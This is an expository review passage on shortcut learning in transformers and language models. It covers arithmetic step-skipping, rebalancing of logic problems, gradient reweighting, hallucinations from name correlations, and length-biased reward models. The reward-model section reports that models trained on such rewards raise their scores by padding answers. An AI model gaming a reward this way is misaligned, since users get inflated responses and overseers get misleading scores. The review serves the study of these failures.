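With error-free training data, both methods always give the right answer. The models learned to use the middle expression, so when the researchers replaced d with a random number, the answer almost always changed to match. Simplicity bias favours the intended behaviour here, because each written step simplifies the rest of the problem. When the researchers swapped the order of the two expressions, the model still relied on the simpler one, so position doesn't explain the preference.

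Errors in the training data can reverse the outcome. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted the middle expression in 10% of examples and the original in only 1%, which made skipping the middle expression more accurate than using it. The model first learned to use the middle expression and reached about 90% accuracy. Then, for a period, it gave nearly equal probability to every answer whenever the two expressions disagreed. Finally, it learned to skip the middle expression and reached about 99%. When the error rates were reversed, the model kept using the middle expression.

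This matches the pattern in the compression account, where a learner adopts a more complex rule once it improves accuracy enough to justify the extra length. When the original expression was harder, as in (a + b) × c − d, it also took more errors before the model began skipping. However, the researchers also changed the modulus from 97 to 29, so the added operation may not be the only cause.

Their evidence that shortcut features encourage skipping is weaker. They used calculations of the form (a − b) × c → d × c → o, modulo 38, and treated 0, 2 and 19 as shortcut values of c because these values can determine the answer or narrow it down. Changing d affected the answer less on these examples, which the researchers interpret as skipping.

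But changing d should have less effect here, even for a model that always uses the written step. If c is 0, the answer is 0 whatever d is. If c is 19, a random replacement for d leaves the right answer unchanged half the time, and if c is 2, it does so about 5% of the time. A model that always used the written step would therefore keep its answer in about 52% of these cases, compared with about 8% over all values of c. The researchers' other measures have the same problem, because a wrong d can still lead to the right answer.

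### Rebalancing deduction problems

Another way to discourage shortcuts is to change the data so that simple counts no longer predict the answer. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) did this for logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "if A and B, then C", and the model must decide whether a given statement follows.

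In randomly generated logic problems, the answer is more likely to be yes when there are more rules or when the statement appears more often. A model can use these counts to guess the answer without doing any deduction. Vompa and Tammet therefore paired each problem with a near-copy with the opposite answer. To make a provable statement unprovable, they removed facts or rules until the proof failed, then added others to keep the problem about as complex. To make an unprovable statement provable, they added one rule that completes a proof and removed another rule with the same conclusion.

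The near-copies have correlations in the opposite direction, so the combined data have almost none.

| Feature | Correlation with "yes", original data | Near-copies | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Times the statement appears | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.131 | −0.021 |

They then trained eight-layer transformers with and without this rebalancing, on problems with up to 30 basic statements that needed up to six rounds of deduction, and tested them on problems from a different generator. The benefit depended on whether the model had also learned to write out proofs. A "corrective" form of training included both a direct answer and a step-by-step proof for each problem, but the model could not use either one when producing the other. The next table gives the change in direct-answer accuracy, in percentage points.

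| Test problems | Rebalancing with corrective training | Rebalancing without it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 statements, up to 6 rounds | +7.1 ± 3.0 | −0.6 ± 7.8 |
| Up to 30 statements, 7 to 12 rounds | +9.2 ± 2.3 | +2.2 ± 2.0 |
| Up to 60 statements, up to 6 rounds | +7.9 ± 2.6 | 0.0 ± 8.0 |
| Up to 60 statements, 7 to 12 rounds | +7.8 ± 0.9 | +7.8 ± 1.3 |

Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that can reduce its training error only by using shortcuts has nothing to learn from once the shortcuts are removed. This agrees with Chou and Hoang's finding that some transformers learned a difficult sum only when the data contained an imbalance. Removing a shortcut helps if the model has another way to make progress, and here the written proofs seem to provide one.

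The rebalancing is hard to apply elsewhere because it needs a solver that can check each altered problem. Rebalancing also does not remove some correlations with more complicated properties of the rules.

### Detecting shortcut examples from their gradients

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, keep the data as they are and try to find the harmful examples during training. Their method measures two properties of each example's gradient:

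- A is how closely the gradient's direction matches the average gradient on a trusted validation set. It is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one.
- R is the share of the gradient's size that comes from the final answer instead of the reasoning before it.

With the settings they chose, an example's shortcut score and its weight in training are

S = max(0, 0.3 − A) + max(0, R − 0.5)

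weight = e^(−3S)

An example with A = −0.2 and R = 0.8 has a score of 0.8 and keeps only 9% of its influence. The method also shrinks the part of the remaining gradients that comes from the answer and, when A is low, removes the part along the validation gradient. Removing this part makes sense when A is negative, but when A is between 0 and 0.3, it appears to remove the useful part of the gradient.

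The researchers tested a model with 3.2 million parameters on three artificial tasks. One task is to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. Of the 2,000 training examples, 70% follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule. The table shows averages across the three tasks.

| Method | Accuracy when shortcut and true rule agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
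|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 19.4% |
| JTT | 67.9% | 19.0% |
| Group DRO | 73.5% | 36.0% |
| Removing examples by estimated influence | 76.0% | 47.7% |
| Reweighting only | 75.2% | 40.1% |
| Editing gradients only | 73.5% | 40.5% |
| Full method | 92.5% | 87.9% |

The improvement is large, but the validation set may account for much of it. All 500 validation examples follow the true rule. If the shortcut determined the labels of the 70%, as the description suggests, most training examples on which the two rules conflict have the shortcut's label, so a method without trusted data has no basis for rejecting it. None of the eleven competing methods simply trains on the 500 trusted examples, which would have been a useful comparison.

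Better detection of shortcut examples doesn't explain the result either. The full method scored 0.64 out of 1 at identifying them, below the 0.69 of a simple filter that discards examples the model is confident about. Cao and colleagues also report different results for what appear to be the same settings, with 87.6% and 74.2% in their search over settings and 92.5% and 87.9% in their main results.

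### Names, facts and confident mistakes

All these experiments on reasoning used artificial tasks. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) combines an artificial experiment with tests of large public models. It examines whether correlations in the training text make hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, harder to detect.

In the artificial experiment, the researchers invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined an attribute; otherwise the attribute was random. The researchers trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on descriptions of half these people. They also trained the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about people the models had never encountered.

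As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and recalled fewer facts about known ones. Larger models had the same problem. Methods that detect hallucinations from a model's probabilities or internal activity also became less accurate, including on SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model already trained on ordinary text.

The loss of recall resembles gradient starvation. If the surname gives the right birth city for 90% of people, training puts less pressure on the model to memorise each person's city. Guessing from the surname would also be right about 90% of the time for new people from the same population, so a confident guess isn't necessarily miscalibrated. The guess is a mistake because the developers wanted the model to answer "I don't know" for people who weren't in its training data.

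For the tests of public models, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for these models, so the researchers estimated the strength of each association from Wikipedia. They took the people, places and other things named in a question and in the model's most common answer, and calculated

articles that mention both / articles that mention either

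When this ratio was higher, the models rated their confidence higher and gave the same answer more consistently over ten attempts. Detection methods also became less accurate in the two smaller models, which allowed more detailed tests. In the group with the highest ratios, most of these methods were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial experiment. Two names often appear together because a true fact connects them, so a high ratio doesn't show that the correlation is spurious. Greater confidence may often be justified in such cases. The ratio also depends on the answer the model chose. The results are consistent with large models relying on associations between names, but they don't show that those associations caused the mistakes.

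### Reward models and length

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. If people tend to prefer longer responses, length is an easy feature for the reward model to use. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that most of the increase in reward during such training came from longer responses. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement in their evaluations. A longer answer may be more complete, so length isn't entirely spurious, but a model trained on a reward that favors length can raise its score by padding its answers.

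### Whether larger language models avoid shortcuts

Size alone does not reliably remove shortcuts from language models. A tenfold increase in parameters did not help in the surname experiment, and the earlier results for Tülu 3 and BERT were mixed. Pretraining can make both intended and unintended rules easier to learn.

Size can also change which rule a model learns. Vompa and Tammet increased the depth of their transformers from 8 to 128 layers, using rebalanced data and corrective training. Direct answers became about as accurate as written proofs on problems that needed no more rounds of deduction than those in training, but written proofs remained better on problems that needed more. In Wang, Alazali and Zhong's experiments on modular arithmetic, a transformer with five layers learned to skip the written step much sooner than one with three. In both cases, the deeper model could do more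 of the calculation without writing it down. This made the logic models more accurate but led the arithmetic model to stop using the reasoning it had written.
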